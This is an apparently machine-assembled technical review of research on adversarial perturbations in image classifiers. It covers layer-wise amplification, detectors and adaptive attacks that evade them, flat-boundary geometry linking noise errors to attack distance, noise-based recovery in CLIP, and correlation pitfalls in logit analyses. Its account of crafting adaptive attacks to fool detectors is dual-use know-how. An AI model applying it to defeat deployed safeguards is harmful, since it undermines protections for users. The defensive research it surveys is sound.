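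In their study of ResNet-110, Rothauge and colleagues matched the sizes of the adversarial and random perturbations. They also adjusted for the dimensions of the feature maps, which change between the network's three stages. Both residuals mostly grew in the first two stages, although the attack's grew faster, and the random one shrank only in the third. Growth alone therefore doesn't distinguish an attack from noise, at least in the earlier layers.

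Zhang and colleagues also concluded that ReLUs cause the amplification, because the ratio of the change to the clean activation rose from 1.88 before the thirteenth layer's ReLU to 15.83 after it. But a ReLU can't enlarge the change, so the ratio must rise because the ReLU removes much of the clean activation. Suppose a feature map has two positions, with clean totals (−1, 0.1) and attacked totals (−0.5, 0.6). The change is 1 and the clean size is 1.1, so the ratio is 0.91. After the ReLU, the clean map is (0, 0.1) and the attacked map is (0, 0.6). The change has halved to 0.5, but the clean size has fallen to 0.1, so the ratio is now 5.

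In a further experiment with attacks aimed at ten different target classes, the most sensitive feature maps were largely the same for all targets in the early layers but differed considerably in the late ones. The late residual therefore depends on the class the attacker chooses, which a noise model with no preferred direction does not predict.

### A few large jumps

Those measurements are from 2019. More recently, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, proposed that an attack's growth is concentrated in a few steps between layers. They define the change at layer k as

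dₖ = (length of r at layer k)² / (number of features at layer k)

and the amplification from one measured layer to the next as Aₖ = dₖ₊₁/dₖ, with a tiny constant added to the denominator.

To decide which values are unusually large, they applied harmless changes to clean images: random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. The benign reference for each step is the average amplification under these changes plus three standard deviations. They tested two ResNets and two VGG networks on each of three datasets. On average, amplification exceeded the reference in at least one step for 87.5% of attacked images but only 3.6% of harmlessly changed ones. For an attacked image, the largest Aₖ made up 70% of the sum of all Aₖ.

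The largest amplification most often came at these steps:

| Dataset | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | last features to logits | last features to logits |
| CIFAR-100 | third to fourth stage | fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | third to fourth stage | input to first block |

This is good evidence that attacks and ordinary image changes leave different patterns, but weaker evidence about the cause. Flips and crops differ from attacks in size as well as direction. They change many pixel values a lot, so the change is already large at the input and has less room to grow proportionally. The 70% figure also depends on summing ratios, which gives one large ratio a lot of weight. If one of eight steps multiplies d by 10 and the other seven leave it unchanged, that one step accounts for 59% of the sum.

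### Detecting an attack without the clean image

A deployed classifier receives only one version of an image, so it can't compute r. Yun and colleagues' recovery test instead uses small networks, trained only on benign images, to reconstruct each earlier layer's features from the last features before the logits. The test then compares each reconstruction with the layer's actual features and gives a higher score when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.

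The reconstruction fails when the attack makes inconsistent changes to a layer's features and the last features. Yun and colleagues prove that the error must rise if the attack moves a layer's features further than it moves their reconstruction, and the difference is more than twice the largest benign error. The same argument applies when the reconstruction moves much further than the layer's features. We should expect this after a late jump, when the last features resemble the wrong class but earlier ones still reflect the original image.

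Other evidence suggests that earlier layers do keep some of this information. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* classified attacked images by the nearest class centre in three middle layers. This gave 44% accuracy in ResNet-20 and 46% in ResNet-18, while the networks' own outputs were right about 5% of the time. The attack targeted only those outputs, so these figures don't measure how well the method would work against an attack that also targeted the middle layers.

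Yun and colleagues combined the recovery test with a second test, which slightly transforms the image and checks whether the prediction changes unusually much for the amount the features change. They set the threshold so that the combined detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR10, it caught 99% of PGD images, 89% of images from AutoAttack (a standard collection of attacks) and 85% of gradient-sign images.

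An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, did far better. The researchers ran PGD on a combined objective that rewarded both a wrong label and a low detector score. Of the images the network had originally classified correctly, only 21% to 23% were still classified correctly or flagged. Pairing the detector with an adversarially trained classifier raised this to 93%. Part of that gain comes from the classifier. In a separate test, one adversarially trained classifier had 56% accuracy under an adaptive attack, and adding the detector raised the share of images handled correctly to 83%.

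The attacker faces a trade-off between favouring a wrong label and lowering the recovery score. On successful PGD images, the pixel changes that did one pointed largely against those that did the other, with a median cosine of −0.76. But the adaptive results show that an adversarial example need not leave the trace that the detector measures. Harmless changes can also leave this trace. With the same threshold, the detector flagged 35% of images with strong Gaussian noise and 79% of heavily pixelated ones.

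### Why the measurements disagree

The choice of measure alone can move the apparent jump. Suppose an attack leaves these residuals in a made-up network:

| | Early layer (10,000 features) | Last features (512) | Logits (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of clean features | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Length of r | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Length of r / clean length | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Length of r / number of features | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
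| Squared length of r / number of features | 0.01 | 0.125 | 6.4 |

The residual never gets longer, but relative to the clean features it grows fourfold in the first step and twofold in the second. The measures of Yoon and colleagues and of Yun and colleagues, in the last two rows, grow more in the second step than in the first. They rise 51-fold in that step only because the network has 51 times fewer logits than final features.

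This may partly explain why the largest jump in the ResNets came at the logits only on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 normally has 512 features before the logits. If r kept the same length, Aₖ at the last step would be about 51 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 5 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.5 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Comparing with the benign reference avoids this problem, because the same factor affects both sides of the comparison.

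Length and direction can also behave differently. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Yoon et al., 2026) measured both under random perturbations across the layers of five image encoders (networks that turn images into feature vectors). In the four without adversarial training, the cosine measure of direction fell at similar perturbation sizes in all layers beyond the first blocks, but the length measure followed a different pattern.

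The growth also depends on the attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, images perturbed with PGD or the gradient sign method activated roughly 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images in the earlier layers of ResNet18. The two attacks differed clearly only in the last stage, where PGD images activated far more features. In the experiments of Yun and colleagues, at least one step exceeded its benign reference for 99.9% of PGD images but only 76% of images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. Yoon and colleagues took their perturbations from a different network, so these may have aligned less well with the directions that each tested network amplifies, which could partly explain why they saw so little growth in the convolutional layers.

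Architecture is harder to isolate, because researchers usually change it along with the attack and the measure.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. In each layer, the tokens exchange information through a step called attention, and then a small network processes each token separately. In many of these models, an extra class token collects the information used to choose the label.

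In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) attacked ViT-B, a 12-layer transformer trained on ImageNet, and compared the class tokens of 500 pairs of clean and attacked images. The tokens in each pair stayed very similar in the first three layers, then diverged gradually in the next six and sharply in the last three. In those last layers, the attacked image's token also moved towards that of a target image.

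The attack was designed to make the final class token match the target's, so the two were expected to become similar eventually. It is more informative that this happened late. The outputs of the small per-token networks began to diverge in the middle layers, while those of the attention steps diverged most in the last layers. The tokens stayed more similar after the shortcut connections, probably because these connections carry forward information from earlier layers.

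Yun and colleagues adapted their detector to ViT-B/16, but it worked less well than on convolutional networks. Under PGD, a random attacked image scored higher than a random clean one 91% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100, compared with 99% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. They measured Aₖ directly only in convolutional networks, so the weaker detection could mean that growth is less concentrated in transformers, or only that the reconstruction networks suit them less well.

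In *Later Is Better*, Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026) added random noise to the patch tokens at one layer of DeiT-S, a smaller transformer, and measured the relative change in the final class token. Noise added early had the largest effect. Even so, noise equal to 10% of each token's length changed the class token by only about 6% on clean images and 7% to 9% on corrupted images.

Noise added in a later layer has fewer chances to reach the class token, which explains at least part of the decline with depth. Rothauge and colleagues found that ResNet-110 amplifies attacks more than noise, but neither transformer experiment can show whether transformers do the same. Cha and colleagues did not test attacks, and Islam and colleagues did not compare attacks with random noise of equal size.

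## Can errors under random noise explain errors under attack?

Researchers have compared attacks with random noise more thoroughly at the input than inside the network. They add noise to an image and measure how often the classifier gets the noisy copies wrong, then how small a perturbation an attacker needs to cause an error on the same image. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used such comparisons to argue that errors under noise and errors under attack are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". If so, the mistakes a classifier already makes on noisy images are enough to explain adversarial examples.

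Classifiers tolerate random noise much larger than the perturbations that fool them. Geometry implies such a gap even when noise and attacks cross the same boundary, so the gap is not necessarily evidence against a link between the two kinds of error.

### How much larger random noise must be

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated the size of the gap in *Robustness of classifiers*. Suppose an image x has d pixel values, and the nearest class boundary is flat and lies at distance D. Let u be the unit vector pointing from x straight at the boundary. A perturbation δ crosses the boundary when its component along u reaches D, so the shortest successful perturbation has length D.

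Now let v be a random direction, also of length 1. Its d squared components add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely, so its squared component along u averages 1/d. The component itself is typically about 1/√d. To reach the boundary, noise in this direction therefore needs a length of about

√d × D

For a 224-by-224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is 388. The exact factor depends on the direction. About a third of random directions need less than √d × D, and 1% need less than 0.4 × √d × D.

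Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between noise and attack. Chance picks a subspace with m dimensions, and the attacker then chooses the best perturbation inside it, which lies along the projection of u onto the subspace. The squared length of that projection averages m/d, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length about

√(d/m) × D

Setting m = 1 gives random noise, and m = d gives an ordinary attack. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. For a single flat boundary and m of at least 250, the true length is provably within about 15% of the formula's value with at least 90% probability.

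### How flat the boundary must be

Real boundaries curve. To measure this, Fawzi and colleagues take each point on the boundary between two classes and fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, on either side. If R is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, the curvature is κ = 1/R, which is zero for a flat boundary. Their theorem for curved boundaries requires roughly

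κ × D ≤ 0.2 × m/d

when m is large. An extra constant makes the condition much stricter when m is small.

The ratio m/d appears because noise must travel a long way sideways before it reaches the boundary. Over a sideways distance s, a sphere of radius R bends away from a flat plane by about s²/(2R). Here s is about √(d/m) × D, so the boundary bends by about (d/m) × D²/(2R). At the limit of the condition, this bend is a tenth of D. For m = 1 and d = 150,528, R must be more than 750,000 times D, even without the extra constant.

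Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on two small LeNet networks and two larger VGG networks, using 1,000 images for each. They compared the shortest perturbation they could find in a random subspace with the shortest they could find anywhere. The average ratio was within 10% of √(d/m) for every network and every subspace size, down to m = d/100. They also restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, and found one that was too faint to see but still changed the label.

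The evidence is weaker for purely random noise, because the reported averages stop at m = d/100. Fawzi and colleagues considered κ too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundary. The slices were nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. The κ they estimated from one set of slices satisfied the condition for m = d/1,000, but a slice can miss curvature in other directions.

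The flatness of the boundary depends on how a network is trained. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) found that ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers had significantly more curved boundaries than robust ones, and that curvature fell as robustness rose. The flat-boundary formulas may therefore suit robust networks better than ordinary ones, which are the easiest to attack.

### From an error rate to a distance

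Ford and colleagues worked in the other direction, from the error rate under noise to the distance of the nearest error. They add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The component of this noise along u is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. With a flat boundary, a noisy copy is an error when this component exceeds D. The fraction of errors is therefore

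μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23. With d = 150,528, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. The classifier is therefore right on 99% of the noisy copies, even though an adversarial example lies about 170 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy does. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the image, each value would move by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest step an 8-bit file can record.

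Lowering the error rate increases this distance very slowly. Doubling the distance to 0.47 at the same σ would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were further away than the formula predicts. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true ones.

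One of their examples also shows how the formula can be misused. Under noise with σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class gives a distance for that class alone, and another class may be much closer.

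A second result holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the typical noisy copy. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already near this limit.

However, the inequality applies to the noisy copies, not the clean image. With σ = 0.1 and d = 150,528, the typical length of the noise is about 38.8. A classifier could be right everywhere within 38.8 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. It would misclassify nearly half of the noisy copies, and most copies would be very close to an error, but the error nearest to the clean image would still be 38.8 away. Without some condition on the boundary's shape, errors under noise do not imply that the clean image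 has a nearby adversarial example.

### One boundary, two kinds of perturbation

These results support the claim of a common cause in the sense that noise and attacks often cross the same boundary, and the distance from the image to that boundary determines how much of either the classifier tolerates. But the error rate under noise doesn't explain why the boundary is so close.

The results also do not support the strict additive-noise account, in which harm depends on the length of the residual. In the flat-boundary model, harm depends only on the component of δ along u. Noise of length 39 that just reaches the boundary has the same component along u as an attack of length 0.23, and the rest of the noise has no effect on the label. If the network is close to linear over these distances, the two perturbations also shift the features equally far along the readout direction. The noise may leave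 a much longer residual, but the extra length does not help change the label.

Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, though each method helped more with the kind of perturbation it trained on. Adversarial training also raised average accuracy across a set of common corruptions, but it cut accuracy on the most severe fog from 77% to 44%.

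Handwritten digits were an exception even for noise. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially resists small perturbations well, but under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was only 78%, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, which corrupts random pixels, the figures were 28% and 81%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's thresholding of pixels, which violates the flat-boundary assumption. A network can therefore become more robust to attacks but less robust to noise.

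### Noise that almost never finds the error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that random noise can almost always miss an error that an attacker finds easily. Their first theorem uses the same flat boundary at distance D, but draws the noise evenly from a ball of radius L. The probability that it changes the label is at most

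½ × (1 − D²/L²)^(d/2)

If L is ten times D, the limit is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and below one in 10³⁰⁰ for an image with 150,528 values.

This result is compatible with the example in which 1% of noisy copies were errors, because the two differ only in how long the noise is. A random perturbation of length L shifts an image by about L/√d along u. As images get larger, this shift shrinks towards zero if L is fixed, but stays the same if σ is fixed, because L then grows as √d. For D = 0.23 and L = 39, the theorem gives a limit of about 4% for the larger image, which is consistent with the 1% error rate.

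Sutton and colleagues extended the argument from one image to whole classes. In their model, the images of each of two classes come from a ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls are 2D apart, with a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily if D is small, but in many dimensions nearly all images are still on the correct side of the boundary and about D from it. This is because nearly all of a ball's volume then lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary.

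The classifier is then accurate on nearly all images, and an attack slightly longer than D succeeds on nearly all of them. Random noise of length L succeeds with a probability of at most

(1 − (D/(1 + L))²)^(d/2)

if the images are spread evenly through the balls. With D = 0.05, d = 150,528 and noise 50 times as long as D, this is about two in ten million. A more general theorem covers other distributions of images and boundaries that curve to a limited degree.

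The result depends on the margin D. Sutton and colleagues also considered two half-balls that meet along their flat faces, so that no gap separates the classes. Images then lie roughly 1/√d from the boundary, and noise of fixed length moves them toward or away from it by an amount proportional to 1/√d, so the chance of changing the label does not fall to zero as d grows. Random noise therefore fails to produce the errors because the typical image has a small but definite margin that an attacker can cross but noise cannot.

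Their experiments used small networks, each trained to separate two classes, and two standard ImageNet networks. For each image, they searched along the gradient for an adversarial example. When they found one, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations of the image, drawn from balls whose radii were multiples of the adversarial perturbation's length. The last two columns give the share of successfully attacked images on which at least one random perturbation caused an error.

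| Test images | Pixel values | Attack succeeds | Random, up to 5 times as long | Random, up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 5.1% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not measured | 1.4% |

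Random perturbations found errors least often on the largest images, as the theorem predicts, but they still found them more often than it allows. On CIFAR-10, 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long as D should find an error for at most about 0.02% of images, but they found one for 41%. This is probably because the attack followed a single gradient and so overestimated D. True distances about 1.6 times shorter than the measured ones would be enough to explain the CIFAR-10 figure. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

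Sutton and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and found that this greatly reduced accuracy without making the networks significantly harder to attack. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits, but not with the moderate gains that Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

### Does noise undo an attack?

Noise can also show how stable an adversarial example's new label is. If it were as stable as a clean image's label, the same noise should change both labels equally often.

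*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) reports that attacked images were much less stable than clean ones. Two attacks, tuned to stay as close as possible to the original images, cut accuracy to zero. Adding noise to the attacked images restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, not far below the clean accuracies of 94% and 76%. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and image compression gave similar results at the same distortion, so the amount of distortion mattered more than its type.

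They also measured the gradient of the class probability and its largest second derivative. Both were larger around these adversarial examples than around natural images, so a small change to the pixels could alter the probability more. When the attack moved further from the original image, noise no longer restored the label.

A flat boundary can't explain recovery rates this high. If an attacked image lies just beyond a flat boundary, symmetric noise moves at most half of the copies back across it. For 85% to return, the boundary must bend around the wrong class or form a corner there. The bend can be slight: with σ = 0.1 and d = 150,528, noise would move 84% of the copies back across a spherical boundary of radius 7,500 around the wrong class. That radius is about 19 times the greatest possible distance between two images, so the boundary would look flat in any ordinary slice.

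Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, found the opposite under weak noise. They studied CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into feature vectors and classifies an image by finding the class name whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. They added noise to clean and attacked images and measured how far the final features moved, relative to the features' length. When the noise changed each pixel by up to 1 or 4 out of 255, the features of images attacked with PGD moved less than those of clean images. They called this "false stability". Under stronger noise, the features of the attacked images became disproportionately unstable.

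*Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared attacked and clean images from eight datasets under noise of increasing strength. The attacked images moved slightly less than the clean ones under weak noise and much more under strong noise. The same pattern appeared with Gaussian noise and with changes to colour and geometry. PGD with a limit of 4 on the 255 scale cut CLIP's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.01%. Adding noise with the same limit gave no effective protection, but raising the noise limit to 48 restored accuracy to 60.5%.

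Noise that strong is about seven times as long as the attack. It also lowered accuracy on clean images to about 65.5%, so the attack had lost most of its effect. Strong noise brought the features of attacked images closer to those of clean images with the same noise. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, noise moved the features of clean and attacked images by similar amounts at every strength.

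Malik and colleagues suggest that attacks push CLIP's features into small, isolated regions that strong noise can move them out of but weak noise cannot. This fits their measurements, though they infer the regions from how the features move rather than mapping them directly. The attacks in both CLIP studies were made without knowledge of the noise, so the recovery rates do not measure how well noise would work against an adaptive attack.

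The 2020 and 2025 findings conflict less than they first appear to. Dziedzic and Krishnan used attacks that stay close to the original image, and therefore probably close to the boundary, where a little noise can change the label. The CLIP studies used PGD, which kept raising the loss within a fixed limit and can move an image well past the boundary. The two groups also measured different things, label changes and feature movement, and a small movement can change the label while a large one leaves it the same. The choice of model may matter too, since the 2020 study used convolutional networks and the later ones used CLIP.

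Occlusion also gives evidence of instability, but this evidence is harder to interpret. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* slid a dark square across more than 1,800 CIFAR-10 test images and their attacked versions. At each position it computed the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the classifier is unsure, then averaged over positions. Attacked images had a higher average than the originals under nine attacks. But an image that gets a 50–50 prediction at every position also has a high average, even though its prediction never changes. Part of the difference may therefore come from the classifier being less confident about attacked images before any occlusion.

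### What noise tests can and cannot show

A noise test is most useful for exposing a false improvement. Ford and colleagues examined six kinds of ImageNet defence that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and the denoiser of Liao and colleagues. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. These defences had made gradients less useful to the attacker without moving the errors further away, and the noise test could detect this because it uses no gradients. But the test can also give a bad score to a network that does resist small perturbations, as it did with the digit classifier.

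Passing the test is weak evidence of security. Suppose a classifier labels all of 2,000 noisy copies of an input correctly at σ = 0.1. With 95% confidence, its error rate is below about 0.15%. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 0.30 away. Showing that it is at least 1 away at the same σ would require ruling out an error rate of about 8 in 10²⁴. Larger noise requires fewer samples, but it also moves the copies further parallel to the boundary, where even a slight curve makes the formula unreliable.

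Adding noise to an attacked image instead tests how easily the wrong label or the changed features can be disturbed. A high recovery rate is evidence that the attack depends on a precise arrangement of pixel changes. It does not show how that arrangement affects the features, because strong noise could remove both a residual that resembles another class and one that merely cancels the correct class. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the residual's direction with the clean features and with the features of other classes.

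## Is the change in the features correlated with the clean features?

If the residual r depends on the clean features, the two should be correlated. But researchers who report correlations often compare other vectors, and three pairs are easy to confuse:

| Correlation | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean–attacked | clean features h(x) | attacked features h(x + δ) |
| Clean–residual | clean features h(x) | residual r = h(x + δ) − h(x) |
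| Image–perturbation | logits for the image x | logits for δ alone |

Only the clean–residual correlation tests the claim directly. The clean–attacked correlation can be high because r is short, as it was for the panda. The image–perturbation correlation depends on how the network responds to δ on a blank background, an input that isn't used in the attack.

Each correlation can also be computed either across all the features of one image or across many images for one feature. The results can differ because a residual that is the same for every image is uncorrelated with the clean features across images, but may still be correlated with them within a single image.

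### Why a high correlation can hide a negative one

The clean–attacked correlation does not determine the clean–residual one, because the spread of the features matters too. Let ρ be the clean–attacked correlation, and let k be the standard deviation of the attacked features divided by that of the clean features. The clean–residual correlation is then

(kρ − 1) / √(k² + 1 − 2kρ)

| Clean–attacked correlation ρ | Spread ratio k | Clean–residual correlation |
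|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | −0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1 | −0.16 |
| 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 |

In the last row, the attacked features are unrelated to the clean ones, yet the clean–residual correlation is strongly negative because r includes −h(x), the clean features with their signs flipped. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a paper on brain stimulation, calls this problem "mathematical coupling".

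The formula comes from medical statistics. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, applied it to studies that correlate patients' first test scores with their later improvement. In one simulation, where the later scores had 0.3 times the spread of the first ones, shuffling the later scores among the patients hardly changed the correlation between first score and improvement. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* concludes that when first and later scores are unrelated and equally spread, researchers should test such a correlation against −0.71 instead of zero. The same applies to the correlation between clean features and their change.

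### Comparing logits

Chaoning Zhang, Philipp Benz and colleagues (a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied neuron sensitivity) worked with logits in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. Their method has three steps:

1. Feed the network an input a, an input b and their sum c = a + b, and record the three logit vectors.
2. Compute the PCC between the logits of a and c, and between the logits of b and c.
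3. Treat the input with the higher PCC as the one that dominates the network's response to the sum.

When a is an image and b is a perturbation, the PCC between a and c measures the correlation between the clean and attacked features at the last layer. Neither PCC measures the correlation between the clean features and the change the attack causes in them.

In their first example, both inputs were photographs. Their PCCs with the sum were 0.19 and 0.88, and the network labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the same as the second photograph. They then ran VGG-19 on 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the inputs, and that input had the higher PCC 96% of the time. The higher PCC averaged 0.74 in these pairs and the lower one 0.27. In the other 555 pairs, the sum's label matched neither input, and the averages were closer, at 0.63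 and 0.33.

This supports the method for pairs of photographs, but the test is easy to pass. The label is the largest entry of the logit vector, so a vector that closely resembles one input's logits will usually have the same largest entry. The test also included no perturbations.

The control was Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, added to an image with brightness between 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation coefficient between the clean and noisy images was 0.91, and the logits for the noise alone correlated only weakly with those for the noisy image.

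The method assumes that the logits of two independent inputs have a PCC close to zero. That assumption fails in one of the examples that Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Supplementary Material to Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images*, provide. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the logits for a noisy image had a PCC of 0.92 with those for the clean image and 0.56 with those for the noise alone. The PCC between image and noise must then be at least

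0.92 × 0.56 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.56²)) ≈ 0.19

A likely reason is that a network gives some classes higher logits than others whatever the input. Subtracting the average logit vector over many images would remove this shared pattern.

### Universal perturbations dominate the logits

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to universal perturbations and to image-specific ones, which they computed with PGD. The table shows results for one image in each of three networks. The first number in each cell is the PCC between the image and the sum, and the second is the PCC between the perturbation and the sum.

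| Perturbation | VGG-19, lorikeet | ResNet-152, space shuttle | AlexNet, water tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Image-specific, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Image-specific, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |

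With a universal perturbation, the logits for the perturbed image resemble those for the perturbation alone and have almost no relation to those for the original image. These perturbations could change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1. The noise that left a PCC of 0.91 had a standard deviation 2.5 times that limit, so the size of the pixel changes cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues concluded that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images "behave like noise to them", whereas the perturbation is usually seen as noise added to the image.

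If the images are only a background, an attacker should not need the network's original training images. This idea led the researchers to a new attack, in which they computed targeted universal perturbations for VGG-19 using COCO, a different collection of photographs. Averaged over eight target classes, these perturbations made the network assign the target label to 68.8% of ImageNet test images, compared with 71.6% for perturbations computed on ImageNet.

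However, Gaussian noise could not replace the photographs. With "sea lion" as the target, a perturbation made with a noise background almost never produced the target label, and VGG-19 classified the perturbation alone as a zebra. The network did classify a perturbation made with a plain white background as a sea lion, but adding it to the test images turned only 0.1% of their labels to sea lion, compared with 72% for COCO photograph backgrounds. The network's response to δ alone can therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of adding δ to an image.

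Some images also keep their label when a universal perturbation is added. Zhang and colleagues show a pineapple that VGG-19 still labelled correctly, with over 99.9% confidence. The image's PCC with the sum was 0.96 for the untargeted perturbation and 0.85 for the targeted one. The same photograph also dominated a photograph of a jeep.

The features in a universal perturbation are largely specific to one network or family of networks. A perturbation computed to make VGG-19 predict "sea lion" did so on 76% of images. It produced the same label on 45% of images in the closely related VGG-16, but on only 0.01% in ResNet-152.

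Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, tested how useful these features are for ordinary classification. They perturbed training images towards random target classes, relabelled each image with its target, and trained a new network on the result, so only the perturbations carried information about the labels. On unaltered test images from ten classes, a network trained on image-specific perturbations had 74.5% accuracy, and one trained on universal perturbations had 23.2%. When each perturbation had to work on more images at once, accuracy fell from 74.5% for one image to 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256.

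Yet the universal perturbations looked more meaningful to people. Magnifying them revealed recognisable parts of the target class, such as dog heads and the outlines of cars, and those parts caused most of the perturbations' effect. Universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while image-specific ones fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. A universal perturbation can thus dominate one network's logits and look like its target class while carrying relatively little information that helps a new network classify real photographs.

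### Image-specific perturbations need their image

Image-specific perturbations show the opposite pattern in the logits. The image has the higher PCC in all six cases in the table, so the method would predict that it keeps its label, but the label changed every time. The method therefore fails on ordinary adversarial examples, although it was 96% accurate on pairs of photographs.

One reason is that the label depends only on which logit is largest, while the PCC depends on all 1,000. The untargeted attacks changed the label from lorikeet to macaw, from space shuttle to airliner and from water tower to beacon. Switching between such similar classes may require large changes in only a few logits. Suppose 1,000 logits have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, and the two largest are 20 and 18. Swapping those two changes the label, but the PCC between the original and swapped logits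 is still above 0.999.

The other reason is that the method assumes independent inputs, but an image-specific δ depends on the image x because the attacker computes it from the gradient at x. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) write that such perturbations form features "only in combination with the image". They acknowledge that this violates their assumption and include the results only for additional insight.

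The Jacobian explains why this matters. Let f be the function from pixels to logits, J(x) its matrix of slopes at the image, and J(0) its matrix of slopes at a blank input. To first order,

- in the attack, the logits change by r ≈ J(x)δ;
- with δ alone, the logits are f(δ) ≈ f(0) + J(0)δ.

In a linear network the two matrices would be equal, and f(δ) would differ from r only by a constant vector. In a deep network, the image and the blank input activate different ReLUs, so the matrices differ. The attacker fits δ to J(x), so there is no reason to expect a strong response through J(0). A perturbation whose features resemble those of noise when it is fed in alone can still produce a highly structured residual when it is added to the image.

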